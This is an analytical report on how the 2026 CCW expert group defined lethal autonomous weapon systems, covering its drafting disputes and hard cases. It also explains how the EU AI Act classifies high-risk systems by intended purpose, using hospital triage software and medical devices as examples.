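- Subparagraph (a) concerns people who influence the choice of target in advance. A system stays inside if someone has only given it a set of potential targets or their characteristics, such as the shape and heat of a tank. It falls outside if the people planning, ordering or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or specific group of targets.
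- Subparagraph (b) concerns attacks in which nobody dies. A system that can kill stays inside when someone uses it to injure people or to destroy equipment.
- Subparagraph (c) leaves states free to change the characterisation later, and to exclude or include particular types of system.

Panama asked whether the definition would cover a weapon that takes off a civilian's leg without killing them. Under subparagraph (b) it would, provided the weapon could have killed. A weapon that can maim but never kill seems to fall outside the definition, although few weapons fit that description.

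Paragraph 25 does not mention artificial intelligence. Nigeria and Bulgaria praised it for being neutral about technology, and Chile stressed that it was not restricted to systems that use AI. A program of simple hand-written rules counts if it can do the three tasks, so the group avoided the EU's dispute over logistic regression. But the definition also covers some old weapons. A naval mine that recognises a class of warship by its engine noise and then explodes can do all three tasks without machine learning.

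### From the 2024 draft to the final text

Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, lists six full or partial drafts issued between November 2024 and September 2025 in its *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The November 2024 draft described an "integrated combination" of weapons and components. By December 2025, the wording in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had become "functionally integrated". In that version, a single sentence in subparagraph (a) kept a system within the definition if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets. The June 2026 draft included a second sentence, which excludes some systems. Norway considered the June version a marked step back.

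| Version | Link between weapon and components | Word for ability | Death in the main sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination" | "can" | Only in the name "lethal autonomous weapon system" |
| June 2026 | "functionally integrated" components | "can" | Only in the name |
| Chair's proposal, 31 August 2026 | components "that operate together" | none, though he soon agreed to restore "can" | "with lethal force" |
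| Adopted, 4 September 2026 | "operating together" | "is capable of" | "in a way that results in loss of life" |

The term "functionally integrated" was dropped because several delegations found it unclear. On the morning of 31 August, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the United States said that the term did not work for it, and Israel said that it did not understand what the term meant in practice. Israel feared that the term would cover outside sources of information that were not really part of a weapon. Russia did not object to the term but offered to work on other language as long as the text still covered systems made of separate units.

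The dispute over lethality was older. Russia, India, Israel, South Korea and the United States wanted the main sentence to refer to killing, because the group's mandate is about lethal autonomous weapons. Panama, Austria, Cuba and others replied that international humanitarian law, the rules on how parties may fight a war, has no category of lethal weapons. It protects civilians from injury as well as death. These states had accepted the word "lethal" in the weapons' name only because subparagraph (b) limited its effect.

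Russia first proposed adding "causing death to a person". Norway and Pakistan objected that nobody could then tell whether a weapon was covered until after it had fired. In den Bosch made the same point that afternoon, when he preferred "with lethal force" to wording that describes a result. The adopted phrase, "in a way that results in loss of life", also describes a result, but it avoids the problem only because it follows the words "is capable of". In den Bosch made sure that reading was recorded.

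Some states had already objected when in den Bosch left out the word "can". His proposal of 31 August referred to components that "operate together to" identify, select and engage a target. Ireland pointed out that "to" might refer to what the designers intended rather than what the system could do. India liked the phrase for almost the same reason, since it seemed to overcome the disagreement over whether to use "can" or "designed to". Britain, the United States, Russia and Pakistan all asked him to restore "can", and he agreed.

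### Capability or purpose

On the last afternoon, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, read out the understandings on which the group had worked, according to the United Nations transcript. The words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of attack. The characterisation does not depend on what a system was designed for or on its primary function, and the group had considered proposals to make it do so but had not adopted them. Türkiye, the only state to ask for the floor before he suspended the meeting, did not dispute these understandings.

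A chair's oral explanation is not binding, so a government could later argue for another reading. But it would have to explain why it had not objected to the statement, and why the group had rejected wording that would have supported its argument.

China had made the most far-reaching of those proposals. It wanted the text to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". This would exclude, for example, a device that lights up a battlefield or marks targets but might hit and kill somebody in extreme circumstances. China thought it wrong to treat such a device like a weapon built to kill, and it worried that a broad text would hold back future technology.

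India and Israel preferred the milder phrase "designed to". Israel argued that intended use is a crucial element when lawyers define and review weapons, and that existing CCW protocols already use such language. India was concerned that the main sentence mentions technological components, which are not weapons in themselves and have more peaceful uses than military ones. India said the phrase was not a red line for it.

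Protocol III of the CCW, on incendiary weapons, shows how a purpose test works. It covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fire to things or burn people, and leaves out those that burn only incidentally, such as smoke shells and flares. White phosphorus makes smoke and also burns people to the bone, so whether the protocol covers a white phosphorus shell depends on the main purpose it was designed for, even though the burns are the same either way. India acknowledged that the phrase "primarily designed" had led to disputes, but thought "designed to" without "primarily" would be different.

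He mainly argued that armies use weapons in ways their designers did not plan. He cited the 88-millimetre gun, which German engineers built to shoot down aircraft and which soldiers found to be excellent against tanks. Norway added that intent is hard to prove, and that most designers want a weapon to have some physical effect and leave its use to others. A text that required an intention to kill people would then cover only weapons aimed at people. Switzerland warned that "designed to" would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose.

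Camera drones that drop grenades are an even better argument against a test of design purpose than the 88-millimetre gun. DJI designed its drones for photographers, so a strict test would exempt the bombers that soldiers made out of them in Ukraine. Drafters could extend the test to anyone who modifies a system, as the MTCR does with "designed or modified", but an inspector would still have to find out what a soldier in a workshop intended. Purpose tests have worked elsewhere, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but there inspectors can visit chemical plants and check their order books.

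China's flare device is still a fair example of over-inclusion, if it counts as a weapon at all. Including it does little harm, because paragraph 25 does not forbid anything.

A capability test has its own weakness because software can change a weapon's abilities overnight. Suppose a firm sells a gun turret that requires a soldier to approve each shot, but a hidden setting removes that requirement. The definition's main sentence does not settle whether a disabled function counts as a capability. Hobbyists found a hidden setting of this kind in FLIR's thermal camera, and an army, with better engineers, could probably find one in a weapon. A foreign government would struggle to prove that the setting exists, since the CCW has no inspectors who could ask for the code.

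### Who chose the target

Subparagraph (a) makes the outcome depend on who chose the target, but the cases its two sentences cover are hard to separate. Pakistan pointed out that attack planners usually pick a group of targets by their characteristics. If all the tanks in a certain valley count as a specific group when planners send a missile against them, the exclusion in the second sentence cancels the rule in the first, and paragraph 25 covers very little.

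The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation that promotes humanitarian law, had the same worry. It proposed "group of specific targets", which would require each target in the group to be specific. Bangladesh, Austria, Switzerland and Norway were among the states that preferred this wording. In den Bosch declined because a group of specific targets is just several specific targets, which would make "group" superfluous. He proposed "specific group of targets" instead.

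His closing explanation answered most of Pakistan's objection. A specific group is one that the personnel themselves have identified, such as a particular formation. A category within which the system decides what to attack does not count as a specific group, and a weapon sent against a category still falls under paragraph 25.

This distinction matches the duty under humanitarian law to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military one. *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, explains why choosing a category of target does not fulfil this duty. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. In a working paper, Sari (2026) concludes that commanders cannot completely fulfil the duty when they switch on an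 autonomous weapon, because it concerns the actual object attacked.

Even when a person chooses a specific formation, the weapon still has to identify the targets within it. Suppose an officer sees ten tanks in a wood and fires a missile at the formation. By the time it arrives, four tanks have left and two farm tractors have driven in. The attack falls outside paragraph 25 because the officer chose the group, but the missile's software still determines which vehicles belong to it.

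This problem grows with the delay between launch and strike, so Brazil proposed excluding a system only if the personnel also determined the time and circumstances of the engagement. It accepted that the exclusion should cover "fire-and-forget" missiles, which guide themselves to a target after launch and have existed for decades. But a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles until it finds its target, might search for hours or days. A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour moves one kilometre during a two-minute missile flight and up to 180 kilometres in six hours. By then the operator no longer knows where the tank is or who is standing next to it.

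In den Bosch tried adding "and the moment of engagement" to the text, but nearly every country that used such weapons disliked the phrase. Singapore noted that nobody can know in advance exactly when a missile or torpedo will hit a moving ship, and India made the same point about cruise missiles. Türkiye gave the clearest explanation, recorded in the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. Under the existing text, a system falls outside the characterisation if people choose its target. If people also had to choose the moment, fewer systems would fall outside it, and ordinary fire-and-forget missiles would count as autonomous weapons.

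Britain suggested replacing "moment" with "circumstances", and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack". Pakistan considered the addition the most important improvement in the text. However, In den Bosch's closing explanation of the exclusion covered only who had determined the group of targets, not timing.

Brazil was right about the danger, but the definition is a poor place to address it. The December 2025 draft already contained a separate measure that would limit how long autonomous weapons operate, over what area and against which targets. India and Singapore pointed to the corresponding measures in the 2026 draft. But such measures apply only to systems that paragraph 25 covers, so a munition that searches for one chosen tank for two days would also escape the time limit.

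### Hard cases

The table shows how the main sentence and In den Bosch's explanations apply to systems that are hard to classify, including armed versions of the search drone and the cargo vehicle.

| System and use | Inside paragraph 25? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Air-defence gun in automatic mode | Yes | The crew sets criteria and the gun picks the targets |
| The same gun, with the crew choosing each target | No | Personnel determine the specific target |
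| Missile fired at one chosen tank | No | Personnel determine the specific target |
| Missile sent to find and destroy any tank in an area | Yes | "Tank" is a category |
| Search drone that finds people and drops medicine | No | It has no weapon |
| Search drone that finds people and drops a grenade on them | Yes | It does all three tasks with a weapon |
| Self-driving cargo vehicle with a gun that only a distant soldier can aim and fire | No | It is autonomous only in its driving |
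| Cargo aircraft loaded with explosives that searches for vehicles to hit | Yes | It does all three tasks with a weapon |
| Sensor network that feeds an automatic missile battery | Yes, but it is unclear how much of the network | The components operate together |

The air-defence gun is the clearest case of a weapon that few people want to ban. Warships carry radar-guided guns that shoot at incoming missiles because a sailor would be too slow. These guns can also hit a piloted aircraft, so they are able to kill. Czechia warned against automatically covering air defences and the active protection systems on vehicles, which fire small charges at approaching rockets. The blast from these charges could kill a soldier walking beside the vehicle. The definition's main sentence does not specify whose death counts, so the definition may cover even active protection systems.

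Norway saw no problem with including such guns because they raise no particular concerns about human control and the later rules would hardly affect them. It also argued that, as the rules take shape, states can narrow a broad text more easily than they can widen a narrow one. Schauer noticed much the same asymmetry in officials, who find it easier to exempt the guide dog from a ban on dogs than to extend the ban to the pig. Norway's argument is persuasive only while the text remains provisional. Once a treaty is in force, every exemption needs the agreement of states that may want something in return.

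The two rows on the gun also show that paragraph 25 does not test capability alone. The gun's abilities are the same in both rows, but whether it counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what the crew does. A lawyer reviewing the gun before the navy buys it cannot know how crews will use it, and would sensibly treat it as an autonomous weapon because it might be used as one.

Whether the search drone meets the definition depends on its load and on who decides to release it. When it carries medicine, it can identify a person, select them and fly to them, but it falls outside the definition because it has no weapon, however quickly somebody could convert it. If a soldier replaces the medicine with a grenade and leaves the software unchanged, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon, even though its makers designed it for rescue and its manual still describes it that way. If the soldier picks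 each person on the screen before the drone drops anything, that attack falls outside the definition.

This is more accurate than the control lists, which treat the drone the same whichever load it carries. But it takes effect much later, because paragraph 25 does not apply to the rescue drone until somebody arms it, whereas export officials can stop a shipment of drones at the border. In the EU, the AI Act would stop covering the drone at about the point when paragraph 25 starts to apply, because the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

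The self-driving cargo vehicle would stay outside the definition even if engineers mounted a gun on it that only a distant soldier could aim and fire. It would drive itself, but it could not attack without that soldier. An update that let the gun choose targets would bring the vehicle within the definition. In explaining its support for the text, France said that a system with autonomy in only one part of the process would fall outside it.

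The flying version falls inside paragraph 25 if it searches a road for trucks, but outside it if a crew loads it with explosives and sends it to a building they have chosen, in which case it works much like a cruise missile. Villagers under its flight path would reasonably fear both uses. Humanitarian law covers both, and France and in den Bosch both stressed that it still applies to weapons outside the characterisation.

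### Ordinary equipment as part of a weapon

Sari's main objection on EJIL: Talk! is that the words "operating together" could make the definition too broad. For example, an army's weather station may send wind data to a missile battery that could fire without it. He thinks the older wording, "functionally integrated", would have excluded the station for that reason. Engineers normally build functional integration into a weapon on purpose, as when they design a launcher for a missile, whereas equipment can operate together much more loosely.

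The looseness matters in modern networks, where one sensor may spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may identify it, and the nearest launcher may fire. The next target may involve different sensors and launchers. Sari concludes that one cannot always tell in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. He argues that the text, read literally, might cover a sensor merely because it can contribute to an attack. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of new weapons, so they might have to review such equipment too.

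When In den Bosch proposed the change on 31 August, he said the new words meant the same as the old ones but avoided a term that delegations understood differently and that sounded different in other languages. Sari doubts this, and so did the United Arab Emirates, which found "functionally integrated" more precise. Australia said it did not read the earlier text as covering decision-support systems, which only supply information to an autonomous weapon, and was open to making this clearer.

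Part of Sari's reading goes too far. In the main sentence the capability belongs to the combination, so a weather station that cannot identify, select or attack anything is not an autonomous weapon by itself. But Sari is right that the words don't limit what counts as *part* of one. A sensible reading would count only the components that the combination needs for those three tasks. This would exclude the weather station, but it would in effect restore "functionally integrated", which the group removed.

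Israel's proposal to cover weapons and "their integral technological components" would have excluded most outside equipment. It would also have given armies a reason to keep decision-making software in a separate data centre and call it external. The group chose a text that is hard to evade but unclear about what counts as part of the weapon. That is reasonable for a working text, but lawyers would want a clearer boundary in a treaty.

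Paragraph 25 could also cover a civilian network. Suppose a town installs cameras along a river to warn of floods, and in wartime the army uses the pictures to guide automatic missiles. The cameras then operate together with a weapon. But paragraph 25 leaves the town little worse off, because existing humanitarian law already allows an enemy to attack a civilian object while its use contributes effectively to military action. When the army disconnects the cameras, they count as a flood-warning system again under both rules.

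### Protection for unarmed systems

Paragraph 25 protects civilian technology mainly by applying only to weapons. The missile list covers the farm drone with a 40-litre tank whatever its range, but paragraph 25 does not cover it as long as it sprays pesticide. Thermal cameras, recognition software and triage programs also fall outside the paragraph, although India is right that each could become a weapon component. An engineer who improves a rescue drone's ability to find people does not have to consult paragraph 25.

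In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles for the talks, listed in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Principle (j) is that discussions and policy measures under the convention should not hamper progress in, or access to, peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies. India wanted the new elements to include a paragraph repeating this and said that many countries in the global South shared its concern. In den Bosch replied that the guiding principles remain valid, but that drafting elements of an instrument was a somewhat different exercise.

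Principle (j) offers little protection on its own. It does not bind states or explain what counts as hampering. It would help a diplomat who opposes a proposal to control components, but not a manufacturer whose government has refused an export licence, since export controls are not measures under the CCW.

On the last day, Türkiye made a broader reservation, which In den Bosch agreed to put in the record. It understood that nothing in the report would affect states' ability to pursue legitimate research, development and industry, or require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. It also read the measures on human control as allowing autonomous navigation and self-protection within a mission that a human has authorised. This is one government's interpretation, and Türkiye makes and exports armed drones, so "legitimate research" may well include weapons research.

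A deletion may matter more to industry than either statement. The December 2025 draft would have had states refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, in den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacturing from the revised draft. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which sounds like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers and the risk that weapons reach the wrong buyers. The deleted paragraph applied only to complete weapons, so it would not have affected makers of cameras or rescue drones.

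### What the elements prohibit

Pakistan said that paragraph 25 sets the subject of the work and does not by itself prohibit anything, permit anything or impose any obligation. Other paragraphs would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and subject the rest to conditions. Paragraph 25 therefore determines which weapons those rules apply to, much as the EU's training threshold does for AI models.

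In the December 2025 draft, one group of provisions prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Another group requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the remaining weapons. States should limit these weapons' targets, area and duration, make sure people can switch them off in time, and prevent them from significantly changing their own mission without human intervention.

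Most of the prohibitions repeat existing law, which already forbids all indiscriminate weapons. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore asked for two additions and urged states not to narrow paragraph 25.

One was a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. It would cover systems "designed or used" so that the presence, proximity or contact of a person triggers them, and systems whose target profile represents a person. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning them. The ICRC found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using such weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking humanitarian law by harming civilians or wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. It also warned that police forces, armed groups and criminals might use them.

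The other addition would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be full of schoolchildren an hour later, and a weapon programmed to find that bus would not detect the change. The ICRC noted that earlier drafts had contained a similar restriction.

Paragraph 25 covers all the hard cases, but these proposals would treat them very differently from one another. The ship's gun that shoots at missiles would remain lawful, and so would the missile that searches for tanks, as long as its users could limit the effects. The search drone that drops grenades on people would be illegal everywhere. The words "designed or used" in the ICRC's ban also make purpose and actual use relevant again. It makes sense to use a broad capability test to identify the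 systems that need attention and a narrower test to decide which of them nobody should have.

Sri Lanka and the Holy See supported a ban on weapons that target people. Norway observed that the group had often discussed the idea and that many states advocated it, though others would handle such weapons differently. On 31 August, the coalition Stop Killer Robots criticised the elements for not addressing the issue and called them a bare minimum.

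### The November 2026 Review Conference

The expert group sent its report to the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Supporters of a treaty wanted a mandate to negotiate one. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort and wanted to finish the treaty within a year.

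The CCW decides by consensus, so each of the 128 member states counted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) had to accept the outcome. The talks ended on 21 November after an all-night session. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that the *Guardian* blamed Russian objections for the outcome, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) named both the United States and Russia.

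The conference instead told the expert group "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reports that the group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding. Because the group works by consensus, the states that blocked a treaty mandate in November can also block that recommendation.

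The ambiguities in paragraph 25 will matter more if the talks produce a treaty than if they produce a political declaration. Under a declaration, governments could share the characterisation and each decide privately whether a particular network or loitering munition fits it. Under a treaty, a state accused of a violation would have a strong reason to argue that its officers had chosen a "specific group of targets", or that the disputed sensor was never part of the weapon. Subparagraph (c) lets the drafters revisit this wording, so states that lost the argument over design purpose can raise it again. On 3 December, the ICRC also called on states, in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), to revisit a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

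## Defining by intended purpose: high-risk systems and medical software

The experts in Geneva refused to define autonomous weapons by design purpose, but the AI Act uses that kind of test. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what its maker sells it for, so two copies of the same program can have different legal statuses if their manuals differ. EU law already treated medical software in a similar way, and many hospital programs must now satisfy both sets of rules.

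Article 3(12) of the Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including the "specific context and conditions of use", as described in its instructions, advertisements, sales statements and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if any of its intended purposes is listed, even if that purpose is not the main one. Human supervision does not change the classification, because it does not change the system's purpose. A triage program therefore stays high-risk even if a nurse confirms every ranking.

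### Products that need outside approval

Article 6(1) builds on the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, which cover lifts, toys, cars, aircraft, medical devices and many other products. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it before sale. Most of these "notified bodies" are private companies that a national government has approved.

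A component can count as a safety component either because its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger or because its failure may endanger people or property. The European Commission illustrates the difference with household gas appliances. Software that adjusts the flame to save gas has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if a fault could cause a carbon monoxide leak. Software that learns a family's habits and schedules the heating is not a safety component, because a fault would only leave the house cold. A system that aims a crop sprayer may also qualify, since it could spray somebody in the field.

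A maker has much less control over the result of the failure test than over that of the purpose test, because the failure test depends on how the product behaves when something breaks. The EU kept the failure test when it rewrote the definition in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), systems that people use solely for convenience, efficiency or similar aims unrelated to safety are not safety components. But under the next paragraph, they still count as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety. The flame software's status is therefore unchanged.

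The failure test does not apply to software sold on its own, such as a diagnostic program that runs on an ordinary computer, because it is not a component of another product. Its maker's stated purpose determines whether it is a regulated product.

### Uses on the list

Article 6(2) covers systems intended for a use listed in Annex III. The list has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democracy. Only the specific uses named under each heading count. Software that decides whom a school admits is high-risk, for example, but timetable software is not high-risk just because a school uses it. The Commission can add uses to the list if they meet certain conditions.

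A provider may exempt a system on this list under Article 6(3) if it is intended only for one of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting university applications by the level of the course;
- improving finished human work, such as tidying the wording of a report without changing its conclusions;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent marking, as long as a person properly reviews the case before changing anything;
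- preparing for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions that a benefits officer will need.

The Commission reads these exemptions narrowly. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders can qualify, but not if it also labels some documents "less useful", because it has then begun to assess the case. Providers also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless on their own, since the Commission treats linked systems as one if their joint output influences a decision about a person. In *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, the law firm Osborne Clarke concludes that one listed module makes the whole system high-risk. That is slightly too broad, because the Commission excludes parts that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

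A listed system that profiles people cannot be exempted. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Predicting who will fall ill is profiling, though merely sorting people by age is not necessarily. The limit can apply even when the people profiled are not the ones the system is aimed at. The Commission's example is a program that looks for odd patterns in past hiring decisions, which would normally qualify for the third exemption but does not if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

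Nobody approves an exemption in advance. The provider documents its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. A national authority can later ask for that document, reclassify the system and impose a fine. This keeps costs low for harmless software, but it depends on authorities having the staff to check exemptions.

### When software is a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that hospital software by Philips was a medical device even though it did not act directly on the patient. The software compared a patient's data with prescribed drugs and warned of dangerous combinations or doses. The court also held that if only some modules of a program have a medical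 purpose, only those modules need approval as devices. The AI Act treats linked systems more strictly.

The regulation divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Makers of most class I devices can certify them without outside help, while the other classes need a notified body. Rule 11 of the regulation's Annex VIII determines the class of most software:

| What the software does | Class |
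|---|---|
| Provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, if a decision could cause serious deterioration or surgery | IIb |
| The same, if a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitors bodily processes | IIa, or IIb if changes in vital signs could mean immediate danger |
| Anything else | I |

Little diagnostic software fits the last row. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national regulators, gives the example of an app that estimates fertile days for couples who want a child. In 2024 a Hamburg appeal court decided that an app that sent patients' photographs and answers to dermatologists belonged in class IIa, although its maker had put it in class I.

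This rule also largely determines whether medical software is high-risk under the AI Act. Software that uses AI and is in class IIa or above needs outside assessment, so Article 6(1) makes it high-risk. The exemptions for narrow tasks don't apply, because they cover only systems on the Annex III list.

### The triage program, step by step

Suppose the maker of the emergency triage program trained a neural network on past patients, so the program is clearly an AI system. If it used a table of points written by doctors instead, it might not count as one, and the analysis would end there. The manual describes the program as a tool for estimating how urgently a patient needs treatment.

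The program may be a medical device, because its purpose, predicting how dangerous a patient's condition is, seems clearly medical. The Commission says only that triage systems "may" be medical devices.

A wrong ranking could leave someone with a heart attack in the waiting room until they die, which suggests class III under Rule 11. The Coordination Group's guidance treats triage as guiding care rather than making a diagnosis, which puts the software in a lower class, IIb, when patients' lives are at risk. Both classes require assessment by a notified body, so the program is high-risk under Article 6(1) whichever reading is right. Its maker has to manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records, let staff oversee the program and show that it is accurate.

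Now suppose the maker removes the medical judgement. The nurse decides how urgent each case is, and the program orders the queue using the nurse's category, waiting times and the number of free doctors. This version is probably not a medical device, but point 5(d) of Annex III covers emergency calls, the dispatch of emergency services and patient triage. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, includes software that prioritises emergency patients without any clinical assessment. The provider could claim an exemption, but ranking patients is more than a narrow procedural task, and ranking them by health data may well be profiling.

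The second version, without the medical claim, is therefore high-risk as well, but the provider can assess it without an outside examination by a notified body. The provider's duties for this version start on 2 December 2027, eight months earlier than for the medical version.

Point 5(d) is clumsily worded. Read literally, the European Union (2024) text covers AI that sets priorities in "the dispatching of" triage systems, but triage systems are not dispatched. The Commission repeats the phrase in its draft guidelines but gives examples of software that does the triage itself, which is surely what legislators meant. A judge would have to reach the same result by considering the rule's purpose, as Fuller recommended with his example of the sleeping passenger.

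### Changing a few words in the manual

The same point covers other hospital and emergency software, and small changes in a declared purpose often change the result.

| Declared purpose | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast recovery times to plan beds | No | Not a listed use |
| Forecast recovery times so doctors can choose whom to send home | Probably | Medical device |
| Transcribe emergency calls and pick out relevant words | No | Does not classify the call |
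| Listen for words that suggest a life-threatening emergency | Yes | Helps to classify the call |
| Send the nearest ambulance | Yes | Dispatches an emergency service |
| Explain common symptoms in general terms | No | No assessment of a person |
| Tell users whether their own symptoms need emergency care | Probably | Medical device |
| Order a van's deliveries of medical supplies | No | Not a listed use |

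The two bed-planning tools could run exactly the same code on the same patients' records. It still makes sense to regulate them differently, because a wrong forecast from the first leaves a bed empty for a night, while one from the second may send a sick person home. A rule based on technique would miss this difference. But a ward that is short of beds may use the first tool's forecasts to choose whom to discharge, even if the brochure describes a different purpose.

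The Commission draws a very fine distinction between the two ambulance call programs in the table. Both turn speech into text and look for particular words. One is high-risk because it compares the call with past emergencies and helps the call-taker judge how serious the case is. The other only saves the caller from having to repeat things. If the second program put the word "unconscious" in bold red type, a call-taker would reasonably treat this as a warning, and the provider could no longer be sure whether the program was high-risk.

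The first question about a symptom chatbot is whether it is a medical device. If it asks about chest pain and advises the user to call an ambulance, it gives information for a decision about treatment, which can make it one. A chatbot that is not a medical device may still be on the list of high-risk uses. The Commission counts a mental health chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to a crisis service as high-risk, even if it makes no clinical assessment. A chatbot that only explains what angina is would have few duties beyond telling users that they are talking to a machine.

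The route planner is the clearest example of a gap. If two clinics need blood and the planner decides which one gets it first, a bad decision could kill someone, just as a bad ambulance dispatch could. But delivering supplies to a clinic is probably not an emergency first response service. The Annex III entry on public services does not cover the planner either, since it concerns the eligibility of individual people. If the same company adds ambulances to its planner, the system becomes high-risk. If the planner also steers a self-driving van, vehicle safety law applies, and the AI Act leaves most of the requirements to that law.

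The Commission gives the example of a system that collects the location and body temperature of casualties from rescue drones and robots and shows this data to the commander on the ground. The Commission considers this a listed use because it is linked to triage, but considers it exempt because the system only presents facts. The system would lose the exemption if it suggested which casualty to reach first. Rescue teams would probably want that suggestion most when there are too many casualties for the commander to assess.

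### The delayed start

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

The official reason was that companies had no technical standards to follow and many countries had not set up their authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. Companies need these standards because a system that follows them is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

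The delay is longer for existing products. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A company with a triage program nearly ready therefore has a reason to sell the first copy before August 2028 and then avoid improving it much, which is a bad incentive for medical software. The Medical Device Regulation still applies throughout, so nobody can sell an unexamined class IIb program.

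The Commission's guidelines were also late. They were due by February 2026 (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), but the draft appeared on 19 May. The Commission took comments until 23 July. Like the guidelines on the definition of AI, the final version will not be binding.

### The dispute over medical devices

Device makers object to complying with two laws for one product. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to address this by moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). Almost none of the Act applies directly to Section B products, but the relevant safety law has to incorporate its requirements. The proposal would also loosen Rule 11 so that more software could stay in class I. Class I software needs no notified body,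 so AI in that class is not high-risk under Article 6(1).

The proposal is separate from the July amendment, which moved only machinery to Section B. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes the machinery exemption to sustained pressure from Germany. The association, which represents device makers, had wanted the same approach for its industry. After the political agreement in May, the law firm Taylor Wessing regarded the question as settled, with AI medical devices remaining under the high-risk rules.

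The device makers are partly right to complain about duplication. One notified body can check both sets of requirements together, but the maker still has to document both. The July amendment offers some relief. By August 2027 the Commission must identify requirements it can limit because a product law, such as the Medical Device Regulation, already gives equal protection.

The argument against moving medical devices is that product laws may cover problems such as biased training data and unpredictable behaviour less thoroughly than the AI Act does. A move could preserve this protection. For machinery, the amendment requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. If a similar obligation covered medical devices, moving them would mostly change which law their makers follow. Otherwise, it would remove protections that apply to some of the most dangerous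 software on the list.

### How often classification is unclear

The best-known count comes from the German institute appliedAI, in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). Its researchers applied the draft Act to 106 AI systems that companies use in areas such as recruitment, finance and customer service. They judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not, and could not classify the other 40%, so the true high-risk share in this sample was between 18% and 58%. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk.

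The sample was not meant to represent the market, and the study predates both the final text of Article 6(3) and the Commission's examples. Some of the uncertainty may also have come from short descriptions, which often leave out details that a provider classifying its own product would know, such as who will use the system.

In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer and colleagues, 2023), computer scientists and lawyers classified products and projects from a German AI database under the Act's 2021 draft. They estimated that the Act would regulate about 30% of them, but they often could not tell whether a particular provision applied. They also warned that the database was not representative.

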